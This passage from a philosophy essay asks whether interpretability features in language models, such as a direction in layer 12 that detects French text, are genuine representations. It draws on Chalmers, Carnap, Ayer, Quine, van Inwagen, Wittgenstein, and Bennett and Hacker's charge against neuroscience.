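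A better example comes from work that Thomson and Piccinini cite. Researchers electrically stimulated clusters of rhesus monkey neurons that respond to motion in a particular direction, and the monkeys made more eye movements in that direction. This does change the inner state, but Drayson argues that even here the experiment supports belief in a neural property, such as a firing rate, and not in a representation. The content belongs with Egg's auxiliary properties, because nobody can measure it. Only a theory of content connects the firing rate with the direction of motion.

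Drayson's paper is about brains, not artificial systems, but its first objection clearly does not apply to interventions on neural networks. Researchers can change any activation at any point in the calculation by an exact amount. When a researcher subtracts 2.6 × v from the activations (3, 1), the text and the rest of layer 12 stay the same. Hacking's further condition is also easy to meet. Suppose a team wants to know whether a model refuses dangerous requests as reliably in French as in English, and adds a multiple of v to make it answer in French. The team is then using the direction as a tool to study refusal, which closely parallels Hacking's example of spraying electrons.

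Nanay's restriction to particular instances also matters less for neural networks. A stimulation of an animal's brain can't be repeated exactly, because the brain is never in quite the same state twice. A trained model computes the same function every time, so researchers can repeat an intervention on a hundred thousand texts and use the results to support a general claim about v.

The argument from manipulation is stronger for artificial networks than for brains, and I think we can reasonably conclude from it that the representational vehicle exists.

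It gives good reason to believe that v is a real variable in the model's computation, with effects that don't depend on how anybody describes it. But it doesn't settle what v represents. If raising the score makes the model write French, the state could represent that the text so far *is* French, or it could be closer to an instruction to *write* French, and the intervention has the same result in either case. By Thomson and Piccinini's criteria, the state looks like both a sensory and a motor representation.

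### What fixes the content

To show that a causal variable is a representation, realists need a theory of what gives a state its content. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, calls such a theory *psychosemantics*, after a 1987 book by Jerry Fodor, and finds two principles behind most versions of it. According to the *information* principle, a state represents whatever it correlates with under the relevant conditions, such as those of evolution or training. According to the *use* principle, it represents whatever the later processing and behaviour it drives are directed at. Probes give evidence about information, which depends on what comes before the state, and interventions give evidence about use, which depends on what comes after it.

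Chalmers reports a widespread view that neither information nor use is enough on its own to determine what a state represents. The information principle works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as addition or democracy. The use principle works better for abstract concepts but often doesn't determine which of several contents a state has. Many recent theories therefore combine the two.

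Combining information with use could help settle whether the model makes a mistake about the Marseille sentence. Information alone favours the content "French or associated with France", even if we count only the conditions of training, because some of the training texts were about France. If a high score only makes the model continue in French, the model is treating the Marseille sentence just as it treats French text, which is a mistake. If a high score also made the model more likely to mention Paris or the Loire when writing in English, use would favour the wider content too, and there would be no mistake. Under a theory of this kind, researchers could look for these effects of a high score.

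An account of content based on both information and use doesn't yet give realists everything they need. When the two favour different contents, realists need a way to weigh them that doesn't depend on the researcher's preference. Chalmers says that no theory is close to complete and that it isn't obvious a complete one is possible. He thinks partial theories probably are possible, and that experiments on AI may help to build them.

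Chalmers also sets a low standard for representation, by which even a thermostat plausibly represents the temperature and has a goal, although it has no mind. Layer 12 should easily meet that standard. Chalmers grants that an account of a model's algorithm and its surroundings might predict everything the model does without mentioning representations. But such an account would be hard for people to follow, would leave out why the model acted as it did, and would miss generalisations. The first drawback is about us rather than the model, so a realist has to rely more on the other two.

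Another difficulty is that content may depend on things outside the system, as *externalist* views hold. Putnam imagined a planet where the liquid in the rivers looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical make-up. When people there say "water", they mean that liquid, even if their brains are just like ours. Chalmers suggests that interpreters can include facts about the environment among their evidence, or can settle for *narrow* content, which depends only on internal states. For example, they could usually use "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water". French text is an easier case than water because the model's input contains French text but no water.

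Cappelen and Dever go much further. They think content comes largely from a system's history and surroundings, so people who look for it in a network's computations are looking in the wrong place. Similarly, a banknote's value comes from how people use money, so examining its fibres won't explain it. Their model is Saul Kripke's theory of names, in which a baby receives a name that then passes from speaker to speaker. A later speaker can refer to Richard Feynman while knowing almost nothing about him, because the chain of speakers leads back to him.

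Nobody baptises anything for a neural network, so Cappelen and Dever look for an equivalent in its training. Their imaginary program, SmartCredit, rates loan applicants. Its programmers labelled old cases "high risk" or "low risk" and adjusted the network until its ratings matched the labels. Cappelen and Dever propose that this training *anchors* the program's output to the property of being high risk, and so gives the output its meaning.

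The details of training bring back the disjunction problem. Suppose the programmers mislabelled three people, A, B and C. It is then unclear whether they trained the program on being high risk, or on being high risk *or* one of A, B and C. The scoring rule can matter as well. Of two common rules, the Brier score squares the gap between the program's probability and the right answer, while log-loss uses a logarithm and penalizes confident mistakes far more heavily. If the program gives a true answer a probability of 0.001 instead of 0.01, its penalty rises by less than 2% under the Brier score and by 50% under log-loss. Cappelen and Dever describe a case in which a theory based on one rule implies that SmartCredit represents high risk, while a theory based on the other implies that it represents being a bitcoin speculator or otherwise high risk.

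They choose between such theories by asking which would give the *interpreters* the most knowledge. The answer can depend on how many bitcoin speculators apply for loans and whether the bank is willing to lend to them. This is a sensible way to choose a useful interpretation, but it is awkward for realism. The training history is an objective fact, yet under this approach, what it makes the output mean depends partly on what the bank's staff want to know. Somebody who wants content to be independent of our interests could keep the anchoring but would need another way to choose between theories.

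It is also unclear how to extend the proposal to the example sentence. Cappelen and Dever apply it to what SmartCredit tells the bank and leave the network's internal states for later. Language models learn mostly by predicting the next token, and nobody labels the texts as French, let alone a state of layer 12. Training did reward the model for continuing French texts correctly, which could be said to anchor the state to French, but it equally rewarded the model for continuing English texts about Marseille.

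Externalists can still believe in representations, but externalism changes what the example sentence commits its speaker to. If externalists are right, the sentence is partly about the model's training and surroundings, and two models with identical activations could represent different things. Interpretability researchers could then find the vehicle inside the network but would have to look elsewhere for part of the content. Cappelen and Dever sometimes write as if looking inside were hopeless, but their more careful statement is that internal states may help determine content, which leaves room for research both inside and outside the network.

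### Scientific posit or metaphysical entity

One response to these difficulties is to separate two questions. Philosophers of science can ask whether successful theories mention representations, a project Hochstein calls *methodological naturalism*. A methodological naturalist accepts whatever successful science needs, even if it turns out to be abstract. Metaphysicians can ask how a physical thing could have content at all, which Hochstein calls *ontological naturalism*. Someone who takes this approach accepts representations only if somebody can show how to build them from uncontroversial physical parts, such as causes and correlations.

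Hochstein argues that neither project can begin without the other. An ontological naturalist has to know which cases to explain, and metaphysics alone doesn't determine which ones to start with. John Searle thought that only biological systems really represent anything and that talk of representation in other systems is metaphor, while other philosophers include some machines. A theory that has to cover language models will look very different from one that has to exclude them. Hochstein also cites evidence that the concepts people already have shape what they find when they introspect, so introspection may not provide a neutral starting point.

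Methodological naturalists have the opposite problem, because their idea of success already contains some metaphysics. In 1948 Edward Tolman proposed that rats find their way through mazes using "cognitive maps". On one historian's reading, he meant the term as a metaphor for the causes of the rats' behaviour. John O'Keefe and his colleagues later took the maps to be actual representations in the brain, encoded by *place cells*, which fire when an animal is in a particular location. Scientists can now predict and manipulate these cells' firing very successfully. William Bechtel takes this research to be about what the cells represent, Frances Egan treats the content as a gloss that scientists put on a mechanism, and Miguel Segundo-Ortin and Daniel Hutto suggest that the firing is simply part of the animal's movement. All three accept the same experimental results.

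Hochstein thinks it would be circular to check the two projects against each other, using successful science to support the metaphysics and good metaphysics to support the science. If we start from O'Keefe's theory, we find that the brain contains maps, but only because the theory assumed that it could. We reach the opposite conclusion from Tolman's theory for the same sort of reason.

This goes a little too far. Scientists do begin with assumptions about what they are studying, but Hochstein accepts that these can change as results come in, and if experiments can overturn an assumption, their results don't just reflect it. Hochstein also says that experiments could decide between rival interpretations only if the interpretations predicted different results from the same manipulation. Researchers can test "French" against "French or associated with France" by checking how a high score on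 the French feature affects the model's English. It is much harder to think of a manipulation whose result would depend on whether the state really represents French or researchers only describe it as doing so.

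## Positivism: keeping the language without the metaphysics

If no experiment could distinguish a state that really represents French from one that researchers only describe that way, one response is to stop asking which it is. The logical positivists, whose movement began in Vienna in the 1920s, took this attitude to metaphysics in general. A positivist about neural networks can keep saying "Layer 12 of this model has a feature that represents French text", and testing that claim with probes and interventions, without joining the dispute between realists and their critics.

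Positivists have defended this attitude with two arguments. A. J. Ayer argued that a statement has no factual meaning if no possible experience bears on it. Rudolf Carnap argued in 1950 that when philosophers ask whether a whole kind of thing exists, the only real question is whether to adopt a certain way of speaking. Carnap's argument could work even if Ayer's fails.

### Ayer's test

*Language, Truth, and Logic* (1936) made Ayer the leading English positivist. In its first chapter, *The Elimination of Metaphysics*, he proposes that a sentence is factually significant to people only if they know what observations would lead them to accept it as true or reject it as false. Tautologies are meaningful but state no facts. Ayer calls any other sentence that seems to state a fact but fails this test a "pseudo-proposition".

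Ayer's test requires only that some possible observation be relevant to whether a statement is true. We don't have to be able to make the observation ourselves. In 1936 no rocket could reach the far side of the moon, but Ayer knew what he would look for there, so "there are mountains on the far side of the moon" was meaningful. Similarly, a claim about layer 12 can be meaningful to people who will never see the activations because the developer keeps them secret. The evidence doesn't have to be conclusive either. No finite number of observations could prove that arsenic is always poisonous, and Ayer thought that none could strictly refute a hypothesis, since a background assumption might be wrong instead.

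The claim that the probe detects French with 95% accuracy easily passes Ayer's test, because we can run the probe on labelled texts and count. The claim that the feature represents French rather than "French or associated with France" also passes, provided that the speaker's theory of content specifies which experiments bear on it. But after all the results are in, somebody might still claim that the feature *really* represents French, beyond anything such tests could show. That claim fails because one could assert or deny it whatever the results were, so by Ayer's test neither the assertion nor the denial states a fact.

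Ayer's example is a newly discovered picture that may be by Goya. The experts may never agree on who painted it, but they know what evidence would help, such as marks of forgery or old records that mention the picture. If some of them then argued, as philosophers, that the picture is a set of ideas in somebody's mind, and others that it is objectively real, no experience would help them decide. They could still treat their dispute as one about how to analyse statements that something exists, which Ayer considered a logical problem with a definite solution.

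This exception covers most realists about representation. A theory of content based on information and use is an analysis of "represents" with testable consequences. Ayer's test rules out only the kind of realism that treats content as something beyond all possible consequences.

### Problems with the verification principle

Ayer's verification principle seems to fail its own test. No observation would confirm or refute it, and it doesn't look like a tautology. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Jules Ayer*, however, he held that the propositions of philosophy are linguistic rather than factual. He could therefore reply that the principle is something like a definition of "factually significant", and that definitions don't need evidence. This also lets him answer F. H. Bradley's retort that anyone who sets out to prove metaphysics impossible is a fellow metaphysician,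 because Ayer claims only to be applying a rule of language.

But nobody has to accept a definition. Ayer accepted this one because he thought the function of a factual hypothesis is to let us predict experience, which a statement with no bearing on experience can't do. A realist may answer that "represents" has another function, which is to explain what the model does.

The principle also proved very hard to state precisely. In Ayer's first attempt, a statement is factual if we can combine it with other premises to deduce a possible observation that doesn't follow from those premises alone. Let S be "the feature really represents French, beyond all tests", and add the premise "if S, then the score will be 2.6". Together they imply that the score will be 2.6, which the premise alone does not. S therefore counts as factual, and the same argument works for any other sentence.

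In the 1946 edition Ayer therefore restricted the added premises. He called a statement *directly verifiable* if it reports an observation, or if it can be combined with such reports to yield a new one that they don't yield alone. A statement is *indirectly verifiable* if it can be combined with other premises to yield something directly verifiable that they don't yield alone, and if each of those premises is analytic (true by virtue of meaning) or independently verifiable. Three years later the logician Alonzo Church showed that this version also lets everything in. Take three unrelated observation reports, O1, O2 and O3, and any sentence S, and build this compound:

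(not-O1 and O2) or (O3 and not-S)

If we add O1, the left half is false, so the right half must be true and O3 follows. The compound is therefore directly verifiable, and we may use it as a premise. If we add S instead, the right half is false, so O2 follows and S is indirectly verifiable. The only exception is when O2 already follows from the compound alone, but then O2 also follows from "O3 and not-S", which makes not-S directly verifiable, so either S or its negation always counts as verifiable.

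Ayer still thought that evidence and meaning were closely connected, but concluded that a precise criterion would have to wait for a satisfactory account of how evidence confirms a statement. By 1973 he had also become more tolerant of metaphysics, asking only that a metaphysical theory have some explanatory value. Many realists about representation would accept that standard.

Church's proof does not support the claim that the feature represents French in a sense that no test could detect. If a sentence meets the positivist criterion only through a logical trick that works for every sentence, meeting it gives us no more reason to think the sentence states a fact. But without a general criterion, a positivist has to show case by case that a claim is empty.

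### Carnap's frameworks

Carnap's *Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology* (1950) starts from how people introduce talk about a new kind of thing. Broughton's *Carnapian frameworks* (2021) explains that Carnap was answering other empiricists, who thought he had betrayed empiricism by mentioning abstract things such as properties and propositions in his theory of meaning. The content of a representation is the same sort of abstract thing, so Carnap's answer applies to it directly.

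Carnap says that to speak about a new kind of thing, we set up a *linguistic framework*, a system of new expressions with rules for using them. The two essential steps are to introduce a general term, such as "number", and variables that range over the things in question. We can then ask *internal* questions, which we answer using the framework's rules. For example, we answer "Is there a prime number greater than a hundred?" by proof and "Is there a white piece of paper on my desk?" by looking at the desk.

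"Are there numbers?" is also easy to answer as an internal question, because "five is a number" follows from the rules, so there are numbers. Philosophers who have debated the matter for centuries are presumably asking an *external* question. They want to know whether numbers are real before they accept any framework for talking about them. Carnap thought nobody had explained what this question means. In science, he argued, calling something real means that it has a place in the system, so it makes no sense to ask whether the system itself is real.

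We can still ask whether to adopt the framework. Carnap considered this a practical decision, which can be more or less useful but not true or false. His example is the use of real numbers for positions in space. Every measurement gives a rational number, a fraction, so no experiment could force physicists to use any others. They use real numbers because geometry would be very complicated without them. For example, the diagonal of a square with sides of length 1 has length √2, which is not a fraction.

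Interpretability researchers have made the same choice. A chip stores each activation with a limited number of digits, so it stores only fractions. The direction halfway between the two axes of the toy model is (1/√2, 1/√2), whose coordinates are irrational, so the chip can't store them exactly. Reasoning about such directions is convenient, but it would be odd to conclude that irrational numbers exist inside the computer.

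Our ordinary way of talking about physical objects works extremely well. Carnap likewise took this success as a reason to keep talking that way, but not as evidence that the world of physical objects is real. Realists who infer from a network's success that its states really represent things make the kind of inference he rejected, if they mean "really" externally.

Carnap's treatment of meaning doesn't carry over to networks unchanged. In his semantics, "'five' designates five" is true because of the rules that whoever constructs the language sets for "designates". Nobody set rules for what the directions in layer 12 designate, so "v represents French text" can't be true by rule. A framework for talking about representations in networks needs rules about what counts as evidence for them.

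### A framework for features

Broughton argues that Carnap's frameworks are formal systems, with rules of grammar, meaning and confirmation, rather than natural languages such as English. By that standard, interpretability researchers don't yet share a framework, since they disagree about what evidence justifies the word "represents". But it is easy to construct a small one. Let a direction be a *feature for F* if it meets two conditions:

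1. Scores along the direction sort an agreed set of texts into F and not-F with an accuracy above some threshold.
2. Changing the score changes the model's output in an agreed way. For French, raising it must make French output more likely, and lowering it must make French output less likely.

Suppose the test set has 10,000 texts, half of them French, and direction v sorts 9,300 correctly. Interventions along v have the right effects. One team requires 90% accuracy to call a direction a feature for French, and another requires 95%. If no direction does better than v, the first team says that layer 12 has a French feature and the second says it has none, although they agree about every text and every intervention.

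Someone might ask, "Is it really there?" If they want more evidence, perhaps because v might do worse on new texts, they are asking an internal question, and both teams know how to investigate it.

It could also be a question about which accuracy threshold to use. A team looking for leads to follow up might prefer 90%, while a team building a safety monitor might want 95%. The choice is practical but not arbitrary. Suppose only 4% of the test texts were French. Any direction would be right 96% of the time if its cut-off were so high that every text was classified as "not French". Arithmetic alone shows that accuracy would be a poor criterion on such a test set.

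Or the person might be asking whether any fact about the network supports one of the thresholds. Suppose the researchers measure many directions with the right effects and find that all of them score either below 70% or above 92%. Any threshold between those figures then gives the same list, while 95% would split the upper group. That gap is a fact about the network, and it supports the 90% rule. Carnap's view allows for such facts, because he thought that whether our experiences make a way of speaking useful is an empirical question. He also thought it was a question of degree, and so shouldn't be put in the form "real or not?"

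The 90% threshold doesn't solve the disjunction problem, since v could also count as a feature for "French or associated with France". A team could add a rule that a feature represents whichever property it detects most accurately, or whichever best fits its effects on later layers. The sentence "layer 12 misrepresents the English text about Marseille" would then be either true or false within the framework.

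A realist will object that the team has now decided by convention when the network makes a mistake. Carnap would reply that the team has given a precise meaning to a vague word, which he called *explication*. Ebbs (2019), in *Carnap on Analyticity and Existence*, emphasises that for Carnap an explication doesn't have to mean the same as the original expression, and that we can only judge it as better or worse for some purpose. If the realist thinks that one rule is correct and not just better, Carnap would ask what evidence both sides could accept as relevant. As long as they can't name any, he would regard the question as a pseudo-question.

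### Quine's reply

Quine replied in 1951, objecting first that whether an existence question is trivial depends on how we happen to use variables. As Ebbs explains it, if a language reserves the variable m for numbers, then "m is a number" is true of everything in m's range, just as "m = m" is. We can then rewrite "there are numbers" as "there is an m such that m = m", which is a trivial truth of logic. But if one style of variable ranges over everything, "there are numbers" means that some things are numbers, and has the same form as "there are black swans".

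In the framework for features, variables range over directions, so whether there are directions is a trivial question. But only some directions are features, so "there are features" is an empirical claim. It would probably be false of an untrained network, which is unlikely to have a direction that makes it write French. Even by Carnap's standards, then, whether a model has any features at all can be an internal question.

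Quine's more basic objection was to Carnap's contrast between adopting a language and accepting a theory. Carnap needed some statements to be true because of the rules of the language and others because of the facts, and Quine denied that there was a sharp line between the two. As Price quotes him in *Carnap, Quine and the Fate of Metaphysics*, Quine would accept Carnap's claim that ontological questions concern the choice of a convenient scheme "only if the same be conceded for every scientific hypothesis".

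Suppose researchers at first count any direction with high probe accuracy as a feature. They then find that probes often detect information that later layers ignore, so they add the condition about interventions. We could say they changed the meaning of "feature" or that they learned something about what features are. Quine would see no deep difference between these descriptions. In his view, the researchers revised their overall theory to fit the evidence while keeping it simple and convenient, as scientists always do.

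Ebbs argues that Carnap could give up separate variables for each kind of thing, but only by stipulating that certain further statements are true by virtue of meaning. That would still rely on the distinction that Quine rejected. Carnap had written in 1937 that scientists may change any rule when it seems useful, so he and Quine were closer than their exchange suggests. Quine needs to claim only that the choice between a 90% and a 95% threshold differs in degree from the choice between two theories of how layer 12 works. The stronger claim, that the two choices are exactly alike, is still hard to believe.

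This helps realists less than it may appear to. If Quine is right, they can treat a theory of content as part of a scientific theory and argue for it in the usual ways. But Quine makes science more pragmatic without making metaphysics less so. As Price points out, this does not restore the traditional metaphysician's question, which is whether a way of speaking that we grant is useful is also *true*.

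### Are features like atoms?

Carnap's treatment of numbers is attractive partly because nobody expects an experiment to reveal whether numbers exist. But Perrin's experiments seemed to settle whether atoms exist. Demopoulos (2011), in *On Extending “Empiricism, Semantics, and Ontology” to the Realism/Instrumentalism Controversy*, asks whether Carnap's approach can allow for this.

Carnap's statements about theoretical entities are in tension. In 1950 he listed "there are electrons" among the internal assertions that need empirical evidence. In a later book he suggested replacing the question of whether theoretical entities are real with the question of whether to prefer a scientific language that has words for them. Maddy objected that this kind of view turns the existence of atoms into a choice of language, as if Perrin's experiments had been irrelevant.

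Demopoulos explains why those experiments mattered. Early versions of atomic theory let physicists set important quantities almost at will, and many scientists doubted that anyone would ever find decisive evidence. In 1900 Henri Poincaré suggested that a physicist could assume either atoms or continuous matter and get the same results, though one assumption might take more work than the other. Albert Einstein then worked out how tiny particles in a liquid should move if molecules were constantly striking them, and Perrin confirmed the predictions. Their work used independent kinds of evidence to give new values for the size of molecules and for Avogadro's number, the number of molecules in a standard amount of a substance. It also showed that a particle denser than water sometimes rises by itself, turning heat into work. The atomists' main rivals had relied on a law of thermodynamics that,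 taken strictly, forbids this.

Demopoulos concludes that "Are atoms real?" combines two questions. The internal question is whether there are atoms, which Einstein and Perrin answered by extending the ordinary methods of science. The external question is whether a theory's truth amounts to more than our being justified in asserting it. Realists think it does, while instrumentalists, who regard theories as tools for prediction, think it doesn't. Both sides accept the same evidence for atoms, so more evidence won't decide between them. This version of Carnap's distinction doesn't depend on Ayer's principle or on calling metaphysics meaningless.

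Demopoulos also distinguishes two reasons why a question may seem external. Scientific methods may be unable to address it, or scientists may not have answered it yet. People who called atoms useful fictions because nobody could detect them were wrongly guessing that science never would.

With features, the answer depends on which part of the claim we consider. Directions are like numbers, since every layer has all of them and no experiment could show otherwise. The claim that layer 12 uses one of them to process French is more like the claim that atoms exist. Researchers would have good evidence comparable to Perrin's if probes, sparse autoencoders and interventions, which rest on different assumptions, all led to the same direction. At present, researchers have a good deal of freedom in setting thresholds and the size of an autoencoder's list, much as early atomic theorists had with their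 adjustable quantities. That is a reason to look for better evidence, but it doesn't show that the choice must always be a matter of convenience.

The claim that the state has French text as its content is harder to classify. Realists and their critics can accept the same probe results and interventions, which makes their dispute look external. But a positivist who says no experiment could ever bear on it is making the kind of guess that proved wrong about atoms. To prove the positivist wrong, somebody would have to derive a measurable result on which the two sides disagree, as Einstein did for atoms.

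### Price, Thomasson and van Inwagen

Several philosophers now defend versions of Carnap's view. Price thinks Carnap's case against metaphysics also needs the idea that different parts of language do different jobs. He compares the metaphysician to someone who asks whether a chessboard really should have sixty-four squares. We can sensibly ask whether a different board would make a better game, but not whether the rules of chess are true.

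Quine had complained that Carnap made "exists" ambiguous. Price answers with an example from Gilbert Ryle. The tide, hopes and the average age of death can all be rising, and "rising" has the same core meaning each time, but it would be silly to ask which is rising faster. Similarly, "exists" can have one meaning even though talk about minds and talk about bodies function so differently that comparing the two kinds of existence is a mistake. Price suspects this matters most for morality, possibility, meaning and the mind, and representational content belongs with meaning. If he is right, we should ask what researchers do with the word "represents" before asking what it stands for. He regards this as a question for science, and admits he hasn't shown which differences in function are important.

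Amie Thomasson argues more directly that we can often settle existence questions by trivial inferences from premises nobody disputes. Snow is white, so snow has the property of being white, so there are properties. The parallel argument for networks is that a state of layer 12 represents French text, so it has the content "French text", so there are contents. Like Carnap, Thomasson thinks serious metaphysical debate about such conclusions is misguided, but accepts that the things in question exist.

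Peter van Inwagen defends Quine against both in *The neo-Carnapians* (2020). He denies that "if snow is white, then snow has the property of being white" is true by meaning. If all sentences of that form were, we could infer from "wisdom does not apply to itself" that wisdom has the property of not applying to itself. But there can be no such property, because it would apply to itself if and only if it didn't. At most, van Inwagen says, it is true by meaning that *if the property exists* and snow is white, then snow has it. By the same reasoning, we can't infer from "this state represents French text" that a content exists unless we already assume that there are contents. It is safer to infer only that there are representations, but this still requires assuming that the state represents something, which is what realists and their critics disagree about.

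Van Inwagen also finds the idea of a framework too obscure to be useful, and the two teams' dispute about v shows that we can easily do without it. He borrows an example in which an American and a Briton differ over whether an accident victim was lying on the pavement. They may not be contradicting each other, because "pavement" means the road surface to the American and the path beside it to the Briton. The two teams likewise use "feature" in two senses. Once they speak of "90% features" and "95% features", they can agree in a single language that v exists and is a 90% feature but not a 95% feature, so what exists doesn't vary with the framework.

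Van Inwagen and Carnap both think that "Is there really a French feature in layer 12?" is no deeper a question than "Is there a French feature in layer 12?" Van Inwagen holds that denying the "ontological reality" of something can only mean denying that there is any such thing. Carnap concludes that no metaphysical question remains once researchers have answered the ordinary one, whereas van Inwagen thinks an ordinary answer can itself settle a metaphysical dispute, even if the researchers who give it have no interest in metaphysics.

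## Wittgenstein: use instead of inner objects

Price's advice to ask what researchers do with the word "represents" before asking what it stands for is close to the method of Ludwig Wittgenstein's later philosophy. The positivists had admired Wittgenstein's early work, but his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) contains no general test for telling meaningful statements from empty ones. In it he remarks that asking how we could verify a statement is just one way of asking what somebody means by it. Wittgenstein would describe how people learn the word "represents", what they accept as grounds for using it and what they do after using it, rather than apply the verification principle to sentences about representation, as Ayer would.

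### Meaning and use

The *Investigations* begins with a picture of language that Wittgenstein found in Augustine, in which every word is a name and its meaning is the thing it names. He then imagines a customer who hands a shopkeeper a slip of paper marked "five red apples". The shopkeeper opens the drawer labelled "apples", finds the colour next to "red" on a chart, and counts up to five, taking out an apple at each number. We can understand how the shopkeeper uses the word "five" without finding an object that it names. Wittgenstein concludes that in a large class of cases, though not all, the meaning of a word is its use in the language.

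Augustine's picture is most tempting with words for the mind. If "remembering" has to name something, and nothing we can see fits, it seems to name something hidden. In notes he dictated to students in the 1930s, Wittgenstein considers someone who obeys an order to fetch a red flower. People usually just look around, walk up to a flower and pick it, though they can also carry a red image in the mind and compare it with the flowers. Such an image can't be necessary for obeying orders in general, because someone ordered to "imagine a red patch" would then have to imagine a red patch beforehand, to use as a pattern.

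Wittgenstein does not deny that people remember or imagine things. In sections 306 to 308 of the *Investigations*, he writes that to deny the mental process of remembering would be to deny the remembering. When an imagined critic accuses him of treating everything except behaviour as a fiction, he answers that any fiction he speaks of is a "grammatical fiction". He thinks we first go wrong when we talk of mental "processes" and "states" but leave their nature undecided, hoping to learn more about them later. In doing so, we already assume that something hidden, of a familiar kind, exists and that we lack only the details.

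A Wittgensteinian account of "Layer 12 of this model has a feature that represents French text" would describe how people use the sentence. Researchers say it after a probe has separated French texts from others, and many wait until an intervention has had the right effect. Once they accept it, they feel entitled, for example, to add a multiple of v to get French output or to use the score to monitor which language a model is processing. Carnap would have written rules for this use, whereas Wittgenstein would describe the rules people already follow, however loose. Neither the grounds for the sentence nor its consequences include a small inner item that is the meaning "French", or an invisible link between the chip and the texts.

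### Must anything be stored?

In remark 608 of *Zettel*, a posthumous collection, Wittgenstein says that no supposition seems more natural to him than that thinking has no correlated brain process, so that nobody could read thoughts off the brain. He grants that impulses travel outward from the brain when he talks or writes, but he asks why this order should continue further towards the centre, and why it shouldn't arise out of chaos. He imagines a seed that always produces the same kind of plant as the one it came from, although nothing in the seed corresponds to the plant. We would have to know the seed's history to know what will grow from it. He concludes in remark 609 that physiologists may be unable to investigate some psychological phenomena because nothing physiological corresponds to them.

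In remark 610 Wittgenstein recognises a man he saw years ago and remembers his name. He asks why anything must have been stored in his nervous system, in any form, for this to happen. If the idea that nothing need have been stored upsets our concept of causality, he adds, it is high time somebody upset it.

Taken literally, this is a bold guess about physiology. McDonough (2004), in *Wittgenstein, German Organicism, Chaos, and the Center of Life*, relates the remark about seeds to German organicism, a tradition that understood living things as wholes rather than assemblies of parts. *The 'Prejudice in favour of Psychophysical Parallelism'* (1973) instead identifies Wittgenstein's target as the idea that some process must mediate between an event and our later memory of it. On this reading, people who put this process in the brain make the same mistake as people who put it in an immaterial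 mind, though the two groups think of themselves as opponents.

On a more modest reading, Wittgenstein questions only whether there must be a trace. We judge whether someone remembers a name by what they say and do, and people made such judgments long before anybody had heard of neurons. So the concept of remembering doesn't guarantee that there is a trace, although physiologists might still find one.

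David Stern proposed in 1991 that Wittgenstein was attacking a particular theory of memory, in which the brain stores records structured like sentences, each in its own place, and retrieves them when needed. A nearby remark in *Zettel* supports him. Wittgenstein imagines someone who makes marks on paper while listening to a text and can later recite the text by looking at the marks. The marks are not writing, and no rule connects them with the words. If part of the paper is destroyed, the person gets stuck, so the marks are needed for the recital even though the text isn't stored in them. Stern argued that connectionist models (neural networks used to model the mind) fit this description well, because what such a network has learned is spread over many connections and no single connection records a particular fact.

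Stern's reading makes the best sense of the question about storing, and it partly fits language models. Nothing in layer 12 is a sentence saying that the text is French. But the French feature isn't much like the marks on the paper either, because it is connected with the language of the text by the simple rule that a score above the cut-off means French. The feature is a counterexample if Wittgenstein's target was any state from which we can work out by rule what the system has taken in, but not if his target was only records that have the form of sentences.

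### The charge against neuroscience

In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), the neuroscientist Max Bennett and the philosopher Peter Hacker used Wittgenstein's ideas to attack the language of neuroscience. According to Schaal's *Naming Our Concerns about Neuroscience* (2005), they accuse neuroscientists of remaining largely dualists, even though neuroscientists equate the mind with the workings of the brain. Descartes thought that an immaterial mind believes, decides and perceives, and modern scientists say the same of the brain. Bennett and Hacker call this the *mereological fallacy*, after mereology, the theory of parts and wholes, because it ascribes to a part of an animal what makes sense only of the whole animal.

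Bennett and Hacker (2006), in *Reply to Professor Dennett and Professor Searle*, point out that an aeroplane flies although its engines don't. They apply the same distinction to minds because of Wittgenstein, who held that we can say only of a human being, or of something that behaves like one, that it sees or is conscious. If a small child sees the cat run under the sofa and toddles over to look for it, we can say that she thinks the cat is there, because she does what people with that belief do. Her prefrontal cortex can't search for the cat or look puzzled when it isn't there. Bennett and Hacker conclude that "her cortex believes the cat is under the sofa" is senseless rather than false, because nobody has said what would count as a cortex showing such a belief. They accept some psychological descriptions of parts, such as saying that a leg hurts.

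Bennett and Hacker's more specific complaint about representations is that the brain contains neither maps nor codes. Points in the visual field correspond in an orderly way to neurons in the visual cortex, and neuroscientists often call this correspondence a map. Bennett and Hacker object that someone who uses a map must be able to read it, know its conventions of projection and find their way by it, and that brains do none of these things. They also argue that a code exists only where those who encode and those who decode have agreed on conventions, so there can be no neural code. Scientists can get information from the brain, but they can also get information about past weather from tree rings, where nobody encoded it.

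In *The Representational Fallacy in Neuroscience and Psychology*, Bennett and Hacker (2024) add an argument about vehicles, which they call the medium. A painting's medium, such as oil paint, is distinct from its message, which is what the painting depicts. They argue that mental images and ideas are "all message and no medium", so modelling them on pictures is a mistake.

### Dennett, Searle and the answers to them

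Daniel Dennett thought the charge against neuroscientists was unfounded. Better Movement's *Does The Brain Think?* quotes the main points of his reply. He agrees that ascribing full beliefs to parts of the brain would be a fallacy, but says that scientists ascribe only an attenuated kind, without the usual connotations of responsibility and comprehension. This lets them explain a person by breaking the person down into simpler and simpler agents, until they reach agents so stupid that a machine could replace them. Dennett regards it as an empirical discovery that parts of the brain do things strikingly like guessing and deciding, and he points to the hypotheses that this way of talking has generated. He concedes that scientists have sometimes read too much into talk of maps and images.

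Bennett and Hacker reply that if a part of the brain "sort of believes" something, we don't know what follows, such as whether it then has a sort of reason for a sort of action. They also deny that such talk explains anything. When surgeons cut the main connection between the two halves of a patient's brain, the patient may be unable to explain what the left hand is doing. Some researchers say that the left half doesn't know what the right half has seen. According to Bennett and Hacker, the cut connection partly explains the behaviour, but "doesn't know" merely redescribes it. They contrast this with the comparison of electricity to flowing water, which gave physicists a testable mathematical theory.

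A neural network is a favourable case for Dennett, because we know that his series of ever simpler agents ends in multiplication and addition, which nobody would credit with even a sort of belief. But Bennett and Hacker's question about what follows is a good one, and a researcher who says layer 12 "thinks" a text is French should be able to answer it.

John Searle's objection bears more directly on ontology. In *Do Brains Think?*, Humphries quotes him as saying that the fallacy "is one of confusing the rules for using the words with the ontology". Searle thinks that behaviour may be our evidence that somebody is in pain, but that the pain itself is something else and is in the brain. He also says that the brain is part of a person's body, not part of the person, so he doubts that the fallacy has anything to do with parts and wholes.

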